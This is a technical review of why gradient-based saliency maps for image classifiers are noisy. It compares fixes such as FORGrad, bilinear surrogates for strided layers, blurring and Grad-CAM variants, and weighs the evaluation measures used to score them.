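VGG16 has no strided convolutions, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of pooling. Its convolutional layers smoothed the gradient within each block, and each max-pooling layer made it rough again. Average-pooling in the same places left less fine detail than the convolutions did. Setting the stride of the max-pooling to 1 also reduced the fine detail, while raising it from 2 to 4 made little difference. With a stride of 1, each window still selects a maximum, but the windows overlap and the map does not shrink. Selecting a maximum therefore seems to roughen the gradient mainly when it is combined with downsampling.

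### Is the fine detail useful?

A rough gradient might still be an accurate one. To find out, Muzellec and colleagues used the gradient for the job that defines it, which is to predict how the output responds to a small change ε in the image:

$$f(x + \varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

They removed all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient and compared how accurately the filtered and unfiltered gradients predicted the network's output. As controls, they used a gradient of zeros, a shuffled gradient and uniform noise. Even with only the coarsest patterns left, the filtered gradient predicted the output almost as well as the full one, and better than any control. In ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, and in a vision transformer, the errors for the zero and shuffled gradients were about ten times as large as those for the most heavily filtered gradient.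 They conclude that the high frequencies carry no useful information and count as noise.

That conclusion depends on the choice of ε. The predicted change ε · ∇f(x) is a sum over frequencies, where each term multiplies the gradient's component at that frequency by ε's component at the same frequency. If ε lacks a frequency, that term is zero, however strong the frequency is in the gradient. The test therefore shows only that the fine detail hardly matters for the changes they tried. If the change were itself fine-grained, as many adversarial alterations are, the discarded part of the gradient would matter most.

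### Filtering the gradient

If the fine detail is noise, removing it should improve the maps. Muzellec and colleagues propose FORGrad, a filter that removes high frequencies from the gradient before the attribution method uses it. They score the faithfulness of each candidate cut-off on 1,280 ImageNet images as the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. They keep the cut-off with the highest average score and evaluate it on another 1,280 images.

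The table gives their ResNet50 results before and after filtering. The second measure, μFidelity, blanks out random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in the class score with the attribution of those pixels. Sensitivity is the distance between the map for an image and the map for a noisy copy, so lower is better. VarGrad works like SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the maps instead of their average.

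| Method | Faithfulness | μFidelity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.40 → 0.39 | 0.67 → 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.42 → 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.72 → 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.45 → 0.44 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.46 → 0.44 | 0.003 → 0.004 |

After filtering, SmoothGrad scores higher on faithfulness than Grad-CAM (0.31) and close to RISE (0.41). RISE records how the output changes when random parts of the image are hidden, without using the gradient. It took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with 48 for filtered SmoothGrad and less than one for a filtered saliency map. Filtering did not improve the score of VarGrad, which was already one of the highest among the gradient methods.

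The cut-offs are also much lower than removing a fine grid requires. In a 224-pixel image, a pattern that repeats every two pixels has 112 cycles, and one that repeats every 16 pixels has 14. The best cut-off for gradient times input was 10 cycles, which removes both patterns but also all other detail that fine, leaving a map about as coarse as a Grad-CAM heatmap. The improvement could therefore come from smoothing in general, so it is not specific evidence that the grid was the problem.

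### How much of the improvement is real?

FORGrad picks the cut-off that maximises faithfulness, and faithfulness is the measure that improves most. Using separate images for the evaluation rules out a cut-off that happens to suit one set of photographs. It does not rule out a cut-off that exploits a weakness of the measure, such as a preference for smooth maps. Muzellec and colleagues checked for this with maps that carry no information, namely a smooth blob at a random place and the same pixel values scattered over the image:

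| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Faithfulness | μFidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Random blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 | 0.140 |
| Scattered pixels | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.310 |

Randomly placed blobs do not get higher faithfulness scores than scattered pixels, which counts against the suspicion. However, this check does not show whether a blob on the object would score higher than scattered pixels on the object. Inserting a connected patch of a dog's face might help the network more than inserting the same number of isolated pixels, even if both maps were equally accurate about what the network uses.

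The same table may explain the flat μFidelity results. Randomly scattered pixels contain no information but score 0.310 on that measure, more than twice the blob's score. Filtering a map removes the advantage of scatter, so an unchanged score could hide a real improvement, or there could have been none. Deletion has a similar bias, and the saliency map scored barely better on it than random scatter.

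Most of the improvement comes from insertion. Muzellec and colleagues repeated the evaluation with random noise in place of the blank value for missing pixels. For saliency maps, the insertion score rose from 0.27 to 0.37, while deletion got slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09. SmoothGrad's gain in faithfulness shrank from 0.14 to 0.03. They also calculated Bayes factors, which measure the strength of the evidence for a difference over no difference, and count values above 5 as substantial. The Bayes factor was 11.33 for insertion and 1.79 for deletion.

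The gains were smaller in the vision transformer, where saliency maps improved from 0.09 to 0.10 and SmoothGrad from 0.11 to 0.17. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to the lack of max-pooling and striding between a transformer's layers, which fits their account of the noise. The ConvNeXt results fit it less well, because saliency maps improved from −0.01 to 0.06 but Integrated Gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07.

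An independent test in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) found much smaller gains. It applied FORGrad to three gradient methods and measured faithfulness on 1,000 ImageNet images. Scores rose from 0.294 to 0.308 for saliency maps, from 0.374 to 0.407 for Integrated Gradients, and from 0.343 to 0.354 for Grad-SHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients. The gain for saliency maps was 5%, compared with more than 50% in the original results. The paper labels these scores as ResNet50, but the unfiltered ones equal its averages over four networks, including a vision transformer. If the filtered scores are also averages, networks that benefit little from filtering may account for part of the gap between the two results.

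*Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) raises a different objection, that FORGrad uses one cut-off for every image and can only suppress high frequencies. A network that recognises a zebra by its stripes and a ball by its outline might need a different cut-off for each. Filtering by frequency also can't separate a grid from real detail at the same frequency.

### Replacing the strided layers

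Herdt and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the layers that produce the grid. They study maps at hidden layers, where the grid is most disruptive. In their examples from ResNet34, the map at the input looked smooth, while the maps at deeper layers had a strong checkerboard. Magnification may be part of the reason. A 28 × 28 hidden map is enlarged eightfold to cover an image 224 pixels wide, so a pattern that repeats every two positions in the map repeats every 16 pixels in the image.

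Their main method replaces each strided convolution after the first with a "bilinear surrogate", made of a stride-1 convolution, bilinear downsampling and another stride-1 convolution. They train each surrogate to reproduce the output of the layer it replaces and leave the rest of the network unchanged. A second method needs less computation and changes only the backward pass. It makes four copies of the gradient that leaves a strided layer, shifts them by zero or one pixel in each direction and averages them. In the 16 × 16 example, this gives every pixel (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5 and the checkerboard disappears. A third method applies the same shifts in the forward pass, so the smoothed gradient is the gradient of a network whose accuracy can be measured.

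They tested all three with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference image and passes the difference back to the input. The table shows changes relative to the original network for DeepLIFT maps at hidden layers. Total variation is averaged over four networks, and insertion and deletion over the three that classify ImageNet photographs.

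| Method | Accuracy, ResNet50 | Accuracy, ResNet34 | Total variation | Insertion | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.15% | 73.29% | | | |
| Bilinear surrogate | 76.05% | 73.12% | −10.5% | +2.14% | +11.8% |
| Shifts in the backward pass | 76.15% | 73.29% | −13.9% | +0.84% | +16.2% |
| Shifts in the forward pass | 73.00% | 53.25% | −17.2% | −7.02% | +44.2% |

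The surrogate classifies almost as well as the original. It reduced noise only modestly in ResNet50, where total variation fell by 8.2% for the plain gradient and 8.7% for DeepLIFT. The remaining variation is presumably part real detail and part noise from other sources. Removing the grid can still make a map readable. In a network that finds tumours in tissue scans, the surrogate's map at an early hidden layer showed individual cell nuclei.

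The deletion scores got worse with all three methods, and the smoother the maps, the worse the scores. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network's strided layers may really give some pixels more weight than others, in which case the grid would accurately reflect how the network works. The network would then depend on fewer pixels than the surrogate does, and removing them would lower its score faster. Odena and colleagues had already suspected that striding makes some pixels count far more than their neighbours for no good reason.

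ResNet34's drop from 73% to 53% fits this explanation, since averaging over shifts of a single pixel should do little harm to a network that treats neighbouring pixels alike. The result for the backward pass fits too. Only the map changes there, not the network, yet the map without the grid was worse at identifying the pixels whose removal lowers the score. But deletion also favours scattered maps that contain no information, as Muzellec and colleagues showed with random maps, so part of the 16.2% may come from the measure itself. Shifting the grid by one pixel and repeating the deletion test could separate the two effects. If the network depends on particular positions, the shifted map should score worse than the original, although both are equally scattered.

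## How much worse are explanations computed at early layers?

Shattering and downsampling should both make attribution maps less accurate at layers closer to the input, but only the early layers have enough resolution for a detailed map. For a 224 × 224 photograph, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet produces 7 × 7 feature maps. If a heatmap of that size is enlarged to cover the photograph, 99.9% of its values are interpolated, as Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) point out in *CAMERAS*. Measuring how much accuracy is lost by using an early layer requires running the same methods at several layers, on images where the correct attribution is known.

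### Image grids with a known relevant cell

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, ran such a comparison on VGG11 and ResNet18. They extended it to seven networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152, in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). They put four ImageNet photographs from different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and compute a map for one of the classes. The network must have classified each photograph on its own with at least 99% confidence. The score, which they call GridPG (for "grid pointing game"), is the share of positive attribution that falls in the right cell:

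$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{\text{all } p} A^+(p)}$$

Here $A^+(p)$ is the attribution of pixel $p$ if it is positive, and zero otherwise. A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25. Each method produced 2,000 maps, one for each cell of 500 grids.

A procedure that ignores the network is less likely to score well on GridPG than on localisation with a box around the object. The shares of a map that fall in the four grid cells add up to 1. A procedure that draws the same map for all four classes, such as one that outlines prominent objects without using the network, therefore averages exactly 0.25, however smooth or plausible the map looks.

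A low score does not prove that a map is wrong. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, the logit for one breed may depend on the fur of the other. Rao and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, DiFull, in which the cells cannot influence each other. They pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and give each cell its own classification layers, so any attribution outside the target cell must be an error. They also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class whether or not it affected the score.

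To compute a map at a hidden layer, they treat all the layers before it as fixed preprocessing and explain the rest of the network as if the feature maps were the image. They then enlarge the result to the full 448 × 448 grid by interpolation. In VGG19, they compute maps at the image, the ninth convolutional layer, and the sixteenth and last convolutional layer.

### Scores from the input to the last layer

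Rao and colleagues plot the scores without printing them, so the table describes them relative to the chance level of 0.25.

| Method | GridPG, input | GridPG, middle layer | GridPG, last convolutional layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Close to chance | Poor | About as good as Grad-CAM | Almost perfect at every layer |
| Integrated Gradients | Close to chance | Poor | About as good as Grad-CAM | Almost perfect at every layer |
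| Grad-CAM | Median below chance | Poor | Good | Worse than on GridPG at the last layer |

In the same test at all depths of the seven networks, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients improved steadily from the input to the last layer, while Grad-CAM stayed poor until close to the last layer. The steady improvement is roughly what we would expect from shattering, but Grad-CAM's late jump suggests another cause.

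The perfect DiFull scores are less impressive than they look because the target score does not depend on the other cells. Its gradient there is exactly zero, regardless of noise. DiFull also does not test whether the attribution within the target cell is right. Rao and colleagues therefore treat it as a minimum requirement, which Grad-CAM does not meet.

In a ResNet, the agreement between the three methods at the last layer follows from the architecture. After the last convolution, the network averages each feature map to a single number and applies one linear layer. The logit is therefore

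$$S_c = b + \sum_k w_k \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

and its gradient is $w_k/Z$ at every position of map $k$. Averaging a constant changes nothing, so gradient times input and Grad-CAM assign the same positive values. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero does too, because the function is linear. VGG has max-pooling and three fully connected layers after its last convolution, so there the agreement had to be found by experiment.

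The same formula shows that the gradient contributes little to the good localisation. In a ResNet, the gradient at this layer is perfectly smooth and the same for every photograph, so the saliency map has the same value everywhere, contains no information about position, and scores 0.25. In VGG, the saliency map at the last layer is speckled, with a checkerboard that Rao and colleagues trace to the max-pooling after that layer, and its values are only slightly higher in the correct cell. Multiplying by the activations makes the maps accurate, because features at this depth respond to object parts. Moving a method to a later layer therefore improves both the features and the gradient, so a better score does not show which improvement caused it.

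Later layers are also easier to explain, because a map at the last layer covers only the final step of the computation. Such a map relies on a feature's position to indicate which pixels produced it. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off in which maps near the input explain more of the network in finer detail, but localise poorly and are of little help to users.

### Why Grad-CAM fails before the last layers

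Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, its average gradient. Fahim, Saqib and colleagues (2022) note in *Rethinking Gradient Weight's Influence over Saliency Map Estimation* that this weight scales the map by the same factor everywhere. That does little harm if a feature responds to only one kind of object, but early features respond to edges and colours in any object. Suppose an edge filter has an activation of 2 at both a dog's ear and a cat's ear, and the gradient of the "dog" logit is 1 at the dog's ear and −0.5 at the cat's. Gradient times input gives 2 and −1, which distinguishes the two ears. The average gradient is 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives both ears 0.5, even though the gradients in this example have no noise.

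The problem is extreme at the input image, where the only feature maps are the red, green and blue channels. Grad-CAM can only produce a weighted sum of these three channels, which could not isolate the dog even if the gradient were perfectly stable.

DiFull shows that averaging gradients harms Grad-CAM even at the last layer, where the features are best. The gradient is zero in the corner that cannot affect the score, but Grad-CAM averages it with the gradient from the corner that can, then applies the resulting weight to both. In the experiments, Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the class. If the photographs were identical, it would have to split its attribution equally between them and could not score above 0.5.

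Early features also contain little information about the class. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) set out to explain why Grad-CAM fails everywhere except the last convolutional layer. Jalwana and colleagues credit them with showing that layers near the input learn features that do not distinguish between classes. Rao and colleagues' input-layer results fit this description. Grad-CAM and most of its relatives highlighted edges in all four cells, whatever the class, with median scores below 0.25. A class-blind edge detector would be expected to have a median below chance because edges are unevenly distributed. If a cluttered photograph receives 55% of the attribution and the other three receive 15% each, the mean is 0.25 but the median is 0.15.

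The best evidence against gradient noise as the main cause comes from heatmap methods that do not use gradients. Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM weight each feature map by how the network's output changes when the map is removed (Ablation-CAM) or used to mask the image (Score-CAM). Both localised very poorly at early layers, and Ablation-CAM's scores followed the same pattern as Grad-CAM's through the seven networks. Both methods use the same features as Grad-CAM and, like it, give each feature map a single weight.

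Keeping a separate gradient for each position would avoid the averaging, but Jalwana and colleagues warn that individual gradients are so sensitive that a small change in activation can produce a misleadingly large change in weight. Averaging suppresses this fluctuation but loses the detail. Rebuffi and colleagues' method, NormGrad, instead scores each position by its contribution to the gradient of a layer's weights. In a convolution, that gradient is a sum with one term per position, so it can be split up without averaging. An earlier paper, *NormGrad* (2019), compared the method with Grad-CAM at the end of each of the five convolutional blocks of VGG-16. The most computationally demanding version of NormGrad needs four passes through the network, while methods that search for the best mask need several hundred.

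### Blurring as a test of the cause

Gradient times input has no averaging step that could explain its poor scores at the input and middle layers, and Rao and colleagues attribute them to noisy gradients. Their remedy, blurring the finished map, also tests that explanation, because if the noise is speckle around a correct local average, blurring should reveal the average. They used Gaussian filters up to K = 257 pixels wide, with a standard deviation of K/4.

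Blurring can greatly raise the score because GridPG counts only positive values. Suppose half the pixels in the correct cell have an attribution of 1.2 and half have −1, while in each of the other three cells half have 1 and half have −1. The raw map scores 1.2/4.2 = 0.29, barely above chance. Averaging within each cell leaves 0.1 in the correct cell and zero in the others, for a perfect score of 1.

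In VGG11 and VGG19, blurring made both gradient times input and Integrated Gradients localise far better, and larger filters helped more. With K = 257, Integrated Gradients at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though it explained the whole network. Smoothness alone cannot explain these gains, because a smooth map that ignores the class still averages 0.25. The raw gradient must therefore have contained the information about which cell mattered.

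Blurring did not recover fine-grained localisation from the input-layer attributions, which may not have contained it. At K = 257, the standard deviation of the filter is 64 pixels, more than a quarter of the width of a cell. Even at K = 129, the blurred maps were somewhat coarser than Grad-CAM's. Blurring therefore restores localisation at the input but loses the resolution that makes explanations there attractive. It also moves some attribution across the borders between cells, which slightly lowered the DiFull scores.

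Rao and colleagues also checked whether the blurred maps succeed and fail on the same examples as Grad-CAM. The table gives the rank correlation between the GridPG scores of Grad-CAM at the last layer and those of the two gradient methods at the input, for several filter widths.

| Method at the input | Network | No blur | K = 17 | K = 65 | K = 129 | K = 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
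| Integrated Gradients | VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet18 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | VGG11 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | ResNet18 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
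| Gradient times input | ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Agreement on which cells are easy does not mean that two maps highlight the same pixels, but the maps also looked alike in the examples Rao and colleagues show.

The last two rows are the exception. In the ResNets, blurring hardly changed the agreement for gradient times input and did not improve localisation. ResNets have batch normalisation and the original VGG networks do not, so Rao and colleagues repeated the test on versions of VGG11 and VGG19 with batch normalisation. Larger filters again did not systematically improve the results for gradient times input. Normalisation is the likely cause, because the result was the same in both VGGs and both ResNets, although the VGG versions with and without it also differ in their separately trained weights.

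Their explanation is that batch normalisation scrambles the signs of the contributions, because after centring, the input to the next layer is negative about as often as it is positive. The sign of an input decides whether its product with a weight counts for or against the class. Whether a feature really favours the class then depends largely on the constants that normalisation adds, and gradient times input leaves constants out. For a ReLU network with constants (biases) $b_m$,

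$$S_c(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} + \sum_m b_m \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial b_m}$$

Gradient times input includes only the first sum. It exceeded the tent function's output by 2 at x = 0.505 because it omits the −2 contributed by the ReLU's threshold. Adding up attributions over a neighbourhood does not recover that contribution.

Integrated Gradients has no such gap because it satisfies completeness, which may be why blurring still improved it about as much in ResNet18 as in VGG. Shattering is a competing explanation. Batch normalisation makes shattering worse in plain networks, at least before training. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over many inputs, and spatially blurring a single gradient cannot do the same. Both predict the same successes and failures. Under either explanation, the gradient at a single image is not always a correct coarse map with fine-grained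 noise added.

Rao and colleagues also compared blurring with SmoothGrad at the input layer of VGG11 and ResNet18, using K = 129 for the blur and 15 copies per image for SmoothGrad. They tried noise levels from 1% to 30% and kept the best one. On GridPG, blurring did significantly better than SmoothGrad for Integrated Gradients in both networks and for gradient times input in VGG11, but not for gradient times input in ResNet18, where blurring had not helped. SmoothGrad did better on DiFull because, unlike blurring, it does not move attribution across borders. Blurring takes almost no computation, while SmoothGrad needed a new map for each of the 15 copies.

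### Heatmaps designed for early layers

Several variants of Grad-CAM try to use the resolution of the early layers. LayerCAM, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2021, gives each position its own weight, the gradient at that position if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$M_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \Big) A^k_{ij} \Big)$$

Apart from clipping negative gradients to zero, LayerCAM is gradient times input at a hidden layer. It solves the two-ears problem, because the cat's ear has a negative gradient and so gets no weight. It also passed DiFull at every layer in Rao and colleagues' tests. But clipping prevents errors of opposite sign from cancelling. If a gradient is pure Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation s, its average is zero before clipping and about 0.4s afterwards. Every active feature then gets some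 positive weight on average, which blurring the map cannot remove. On GridPG, LayerCAM's maps at the input were weak and noisy.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Relevance-CAM*, keep one weight per feature map but do not take it from the gradient. They give shattering as the reason. Their weights come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the class score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each neuron contributed. One common rule passes relevance from neuron $j$ to the neurons $i$ that feed into it as follows:

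$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} (w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)} \, R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation, $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight if positive and zero otherwise, and γ sets how strongly the rule favours positive contributions. The heatmap then has the same form as Grad-CAM's, with the total relevance of each feature map as its weight:

$$M = \sum_k \Big( \sum_{i,j} R^k_{ij} \Big) A^k$$

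The parameter γ controls how much relevance can grow as it is propagated backward. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with activations 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −5, so its value is 6 − 5 = 1, and its relevance is also 1. The inputs receive relevances of 6 and −5 when γ = 0, and 3 and −2 when γ = 0.25. As γ grows without limit, these approach 1 and 0. Large relevances that nearly cancel can therefore build up over many layers when γ is small, but not in the limit of large γ, where only positive contributions count.

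Lee and colleagues report that Relevance-CAM outperforms other heatmap methods of this family at layers of any depth, and conclude that gradient-based weights cannot explain intermediate layers. Like Relevance-CAM, Score-CAM avoids shattered gradients because its weights do not involve gradients, but Lee and colleagues find it usually more than 500 times slower, since it needs a separate pass for every feature map. Score-CAM still did poorly at early layers in tests by Rao and colleagues, which suggests that shattering is not the only reason heatmaps are poor there. Relevance-CAM could still be poor at early layers even if it outperforms the other methods.

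Rao and colleagues tested plain LRP, without the feature-map weighting, on VGG19 and ResNet152. With γ up to 0.01, it localised poorly, especially at the input. With larger values, it localised well at every layer, better than any other method. Rao and colleagues explain that a rule that follows only positive contributions preserves the signs assigned at the last layer, so the map at the input largely inherits that layer's good localisation and ignores negative evidence in between. The result therefore does not prove that early layers can support accurate maps. They also show how to rewrite a network so that it computes exactly the same function but LRP moves nearly all the relevance to cells that cannot affect the score. Relevance weights may avoid shattering, but they risk depending on how the network is written.

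Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation*, return to gradients and try to filter out the noisy ones. Their method, LTGrad-CAM, drops all negative gradients and the smallest positive ones before averaging, and adds up the heatmaps from several layers $l$:

$$w_{kl} = \frac{1}{Z_l} \sum_{i,j} g^{kl}_{ij} \, \mathbb{1}\big(g^{kl}_{ij} > \tau_{kl}\big), \qquad M = \sum_l \mathrm{upsample}\Big( \sum_k w_{kl} A^{kl} \Big)$$

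Here $g^{kl}_{ij}$ is the gradient of the logit at position (i, j) of feature map k in layer l. The threshold $\tau_{kl}$ is the δ-th percentile of the positive gradients in that map, so δ = 20 removes the smallest fifth of them. The assumption is that larger gradients are less noisy and belong to more important features. The tent function is a counterexample because it has a steep slope but almost no effect on the output, so experiments are needed to determine whether the assumption holds in practice.

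Their first experiment tested ordinary Grad-CAM at each of the five stages of VGG16, on the PASCAL VOC dataset of everyday objects. They used an automatic threshold to turn each heatmap into an outline, then compared it with a hand-drawn one. The score, a percentage averaged over classes, is the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover.

| Stages used for Grad-CAM | Overlap score |
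|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the input) | 10.13 |
| 2 | 10.87 |
| 3 | 11.68 |
| 4 | 14.03 |
| 5 (last) | 25.31 |
| 3 to 5 combined | 22.84 |
| 1 to 5 combined | 21.57 |

The biggest difference is between stages 4 and 5, which matches the late jump on GridPG. Adding the early heatmaps to the last one made it worse, as Jalwana and colleagues had warned based on Rebuffi and colleagues' work on combining layers. Without gradients, adding the early heatmaps improved it. The next table adds results on KSDD2, a dataset of photographs of industrial surfaces with defects.

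| Heatmap | PASCAL VOC | KSDD2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last stage | 25.31 | 25.73 |
| Grad-CAM, last stage, negative gradients dropped | 26.23 | |
| LTGrad-CAM, five stages, δ = 0 | 26.87 | 33.01 |
| LTGrad-CAM, five stages, δ = 20 | 28.34 | 35.37 |
| LayerCAM, last stage | 26.14 | 20.50 |
| LayerCAM, five stages | 30.83 | 28.92 |

On PASCAL VOC, dropping negative gradients added 0.92 points at the last stage and 5.30 points when all five stages were combined (from 21.57 to 26.87), so the filtering evidently matters most when early layers are included. Even with filtering, adding the four early stages raised the score only 0.64 points above that of the last stage alone. LayerCAM gained 4.69 points from adding them, which suggests that weighting each position separately extracts more from early features than giving each map a single weight, even though individual gradients are noisy.

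On the surface defects, the ranking reversed, and LTGrad-CAM beat LayerCAM by more than six points. Its improvement over Grad-CAM came from tighter outlines. The share of highlighted pixels that belonged to a defect rose from 28% to 41%, while the share of defect pixels it found fell from 78% to 72%. The method has a parameter, δ, to tune, but results generally improved for any value between 0 and 40, and the curve was similar for training and test images.

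Jalwana and colleagues avoid the early layers. Their method, CAMERAS, enlarges the photograph in seven steps to about 1,000 pixels across and computes the activations and gradients at the last convolutional layer for each size. It averages each across the sizes, then multiplies the two averages position by position. Larger photographs add detail by producing larger feature maps, and the averaging steadies the gradients. The researchers report up to 27.5% fewer errors on the pointing game than earlier methods.

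### Noisy gradients or weak features?

All the early-layer heatmaps multiply a weight by a feature map, and either factor can cause a low score. Grad-CAM may score only 10.13 at the first stage of VGG16 because random weights spoiled useful features, or because it applied accurate weights to edge detectors that respond to everything. The overlap score, like other localisation tests, also gives a low score to a faithful map when the network relies on the background.

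Dropping negative gradients changes only the weights, so its effect points to noise in the early gradients, but it is not conclusive because negative gradients can also be correct. An edge at the cat's ear may really lower the "dog" score, and removing such gradients changes the average even in a network without noise. Attributing the effect to noise would require showing that the dropped gradients were wrong, which the overlap score does not measure.

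LTGrad-CAM with δ = 20 improved on Grad-CAM by 9.64 points on the images of scratches and stains, compared with 3.03 on PASCAL VOC. The features that early layers detect seem to explain this difference. Scratches and stains are themselves patterns of edges and texture, which early layers detect well, and there is no second class of object to confuse them with. Gradient noise alone does not obviously explain the difference, although the two networks were trained on different images and may also differ in noise.

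Occlusion uses no gradients, so it offers a partial check on whether noisy gradients make explanations worse at the input. It covers one patch at a time and records the change in the score. On GridPG, occlusion also became more accurate towards the last layer, so some of the disadvantage at the input is not due to noisy gradients. The comparison is inexact because the patch was 16 pixels wide at the input but five positions wide at the last layer, or about 80 pixels in VGG.

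A more direct experiment would keep the feature maps of one early layer fixed and replace only the gradients, for example with their average over many slightly altered copies of the image. If the heatmap then localised much better, fluctuating gradients were the problem; otherwise, the features were too weak or the method combined them badly. The SmoothGrad comparison of Rao and colleagues comes close to this, but only at the input layer, where the features are the pixels.

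## Is the noise an error of the method or a fact about the model?

Averaging an erratic gradient makes sense if the fluctuation is an error. Smilkov and colleagues, who proposed the averaging, suspected that the fluctuation was meaningless, but they allowed that scattered pixels might be central to the network's decisions and asked for further evidence.

The derivative is correct either way. If the noise is an artefact, the score follows a broad trend with tiny wiggles on top, like x + f(x) in the tent example, and the gradient gives the slope of a wiggle that affects no decision. If the noise is a fact about the model, the score does depend on scattered pixels, and a speckled map shows this correctly. The two readings differ on whether the gradient predicts the effect of larger changes. The speckle is informative if altering the highlighted pixels by a realistic amount moves the score as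 the gradient predicts, and an artefact if the prediction fails after a minute change.

### Irrelevant features in the forward pass

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, reject the view that the noise faithfully reflects the model. They also object that many attribution methods rest on untested claims that the noise comes from jumps in the gradient or levelled-off scores. They instead attribute the noise to networks failing to filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass. A patch of background that activates neurons in every layer can then receive a gradient even if it has little to do with the class.

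Saliency maps can highlight useless pixels. In one experiment, a network was trained on CIFAR-10 after the upper left corner of every training image had been replaced with a 10 × 10 patch of random values. Test accuracy hardly changed, but the saliency maps were consistently non-zero inside the patch across the test images.

The patch is irrelevant to the task, but it may still matter to the network. Kim and colleagues used the same patch in every image when they measured the attribution inside it. Training with a patch that never varies does not make the network insensitive to changes in it. A filter that detects edges on a truck also responds to edges in the patch. If changing the patch would change the score, the non-zero gradient there is correct.

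In their other experiment, Kim and colleagues tested hidden layers. They separated object from background in 100 correctly classified images, switched off hidden activations in one region or the other in random order, and measured the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit. The gap shrank more when they switched off object features than when they switched off background features. The network also seemed to keep background features about as often as object features, although they judged this by eye. The experiment supports their claim that less relevant features survive the forward pass, but it does not show that those features have no influence.

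### Rectified Gradient

Kim and colleagues also followed the gradient backwards through Inception v4, a deep convolutional network. In the background it was small at the late layers and grew rapidly towards the input. Their method, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, therefore removes weak contributions at every layer before they can build up:

$$R_i^{(l)} = \mathbb{1}\big(a_i^{(l)} R_i^{(l+1)} > \tau\big)\, R_i^{(l+1)}$$

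Here $a_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, $R_i^{(l+1)}$ is the gradient that reaches it from the layer above, and the threshold τ is a percentile of the products in that layer. Suppose four neurons have activations 3, 2, 1 and 0 and gradients 1, 10, −100 and 1,000. The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so a threshold that lets one neuron through keeps the second. Choosing by largest activation would keep the first, and choosing by largest gradient would keep the fourth. With τ = 0, the rule gives the same map as Guided Backprop multiplied by the input. Kim and colleagues mostly use the 98th percentile, which blocks nearly every neuron.

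They tested the method by blanking out pixels in all CIFAR-10 images and training new networks on the altered images. In one version they removed the pixels that a method ranked highest, which should hurt accuracy. In the other they removed the lowest-ranked pixels, which should leave accuracy intact. Lower is better in both columns.

| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy retained, top pixels removed | Accuracy lost, bottom pixels removed |
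|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Saliency map | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.554 | 0.444 |
| Gradient times input | 0.541 | 0.418 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.543 | 0.419 |
| RectGrad | 0.539 | 0.338 |

Saliency maps ranked the pixels no better than chance. This seems to count against the view that the noisy maps are faithful to the network, but the evidence is limited because retraining shows which pixels contain information about the class, and the original network may have relied on others. A method that outlined objects without using the network could also do well on this test.

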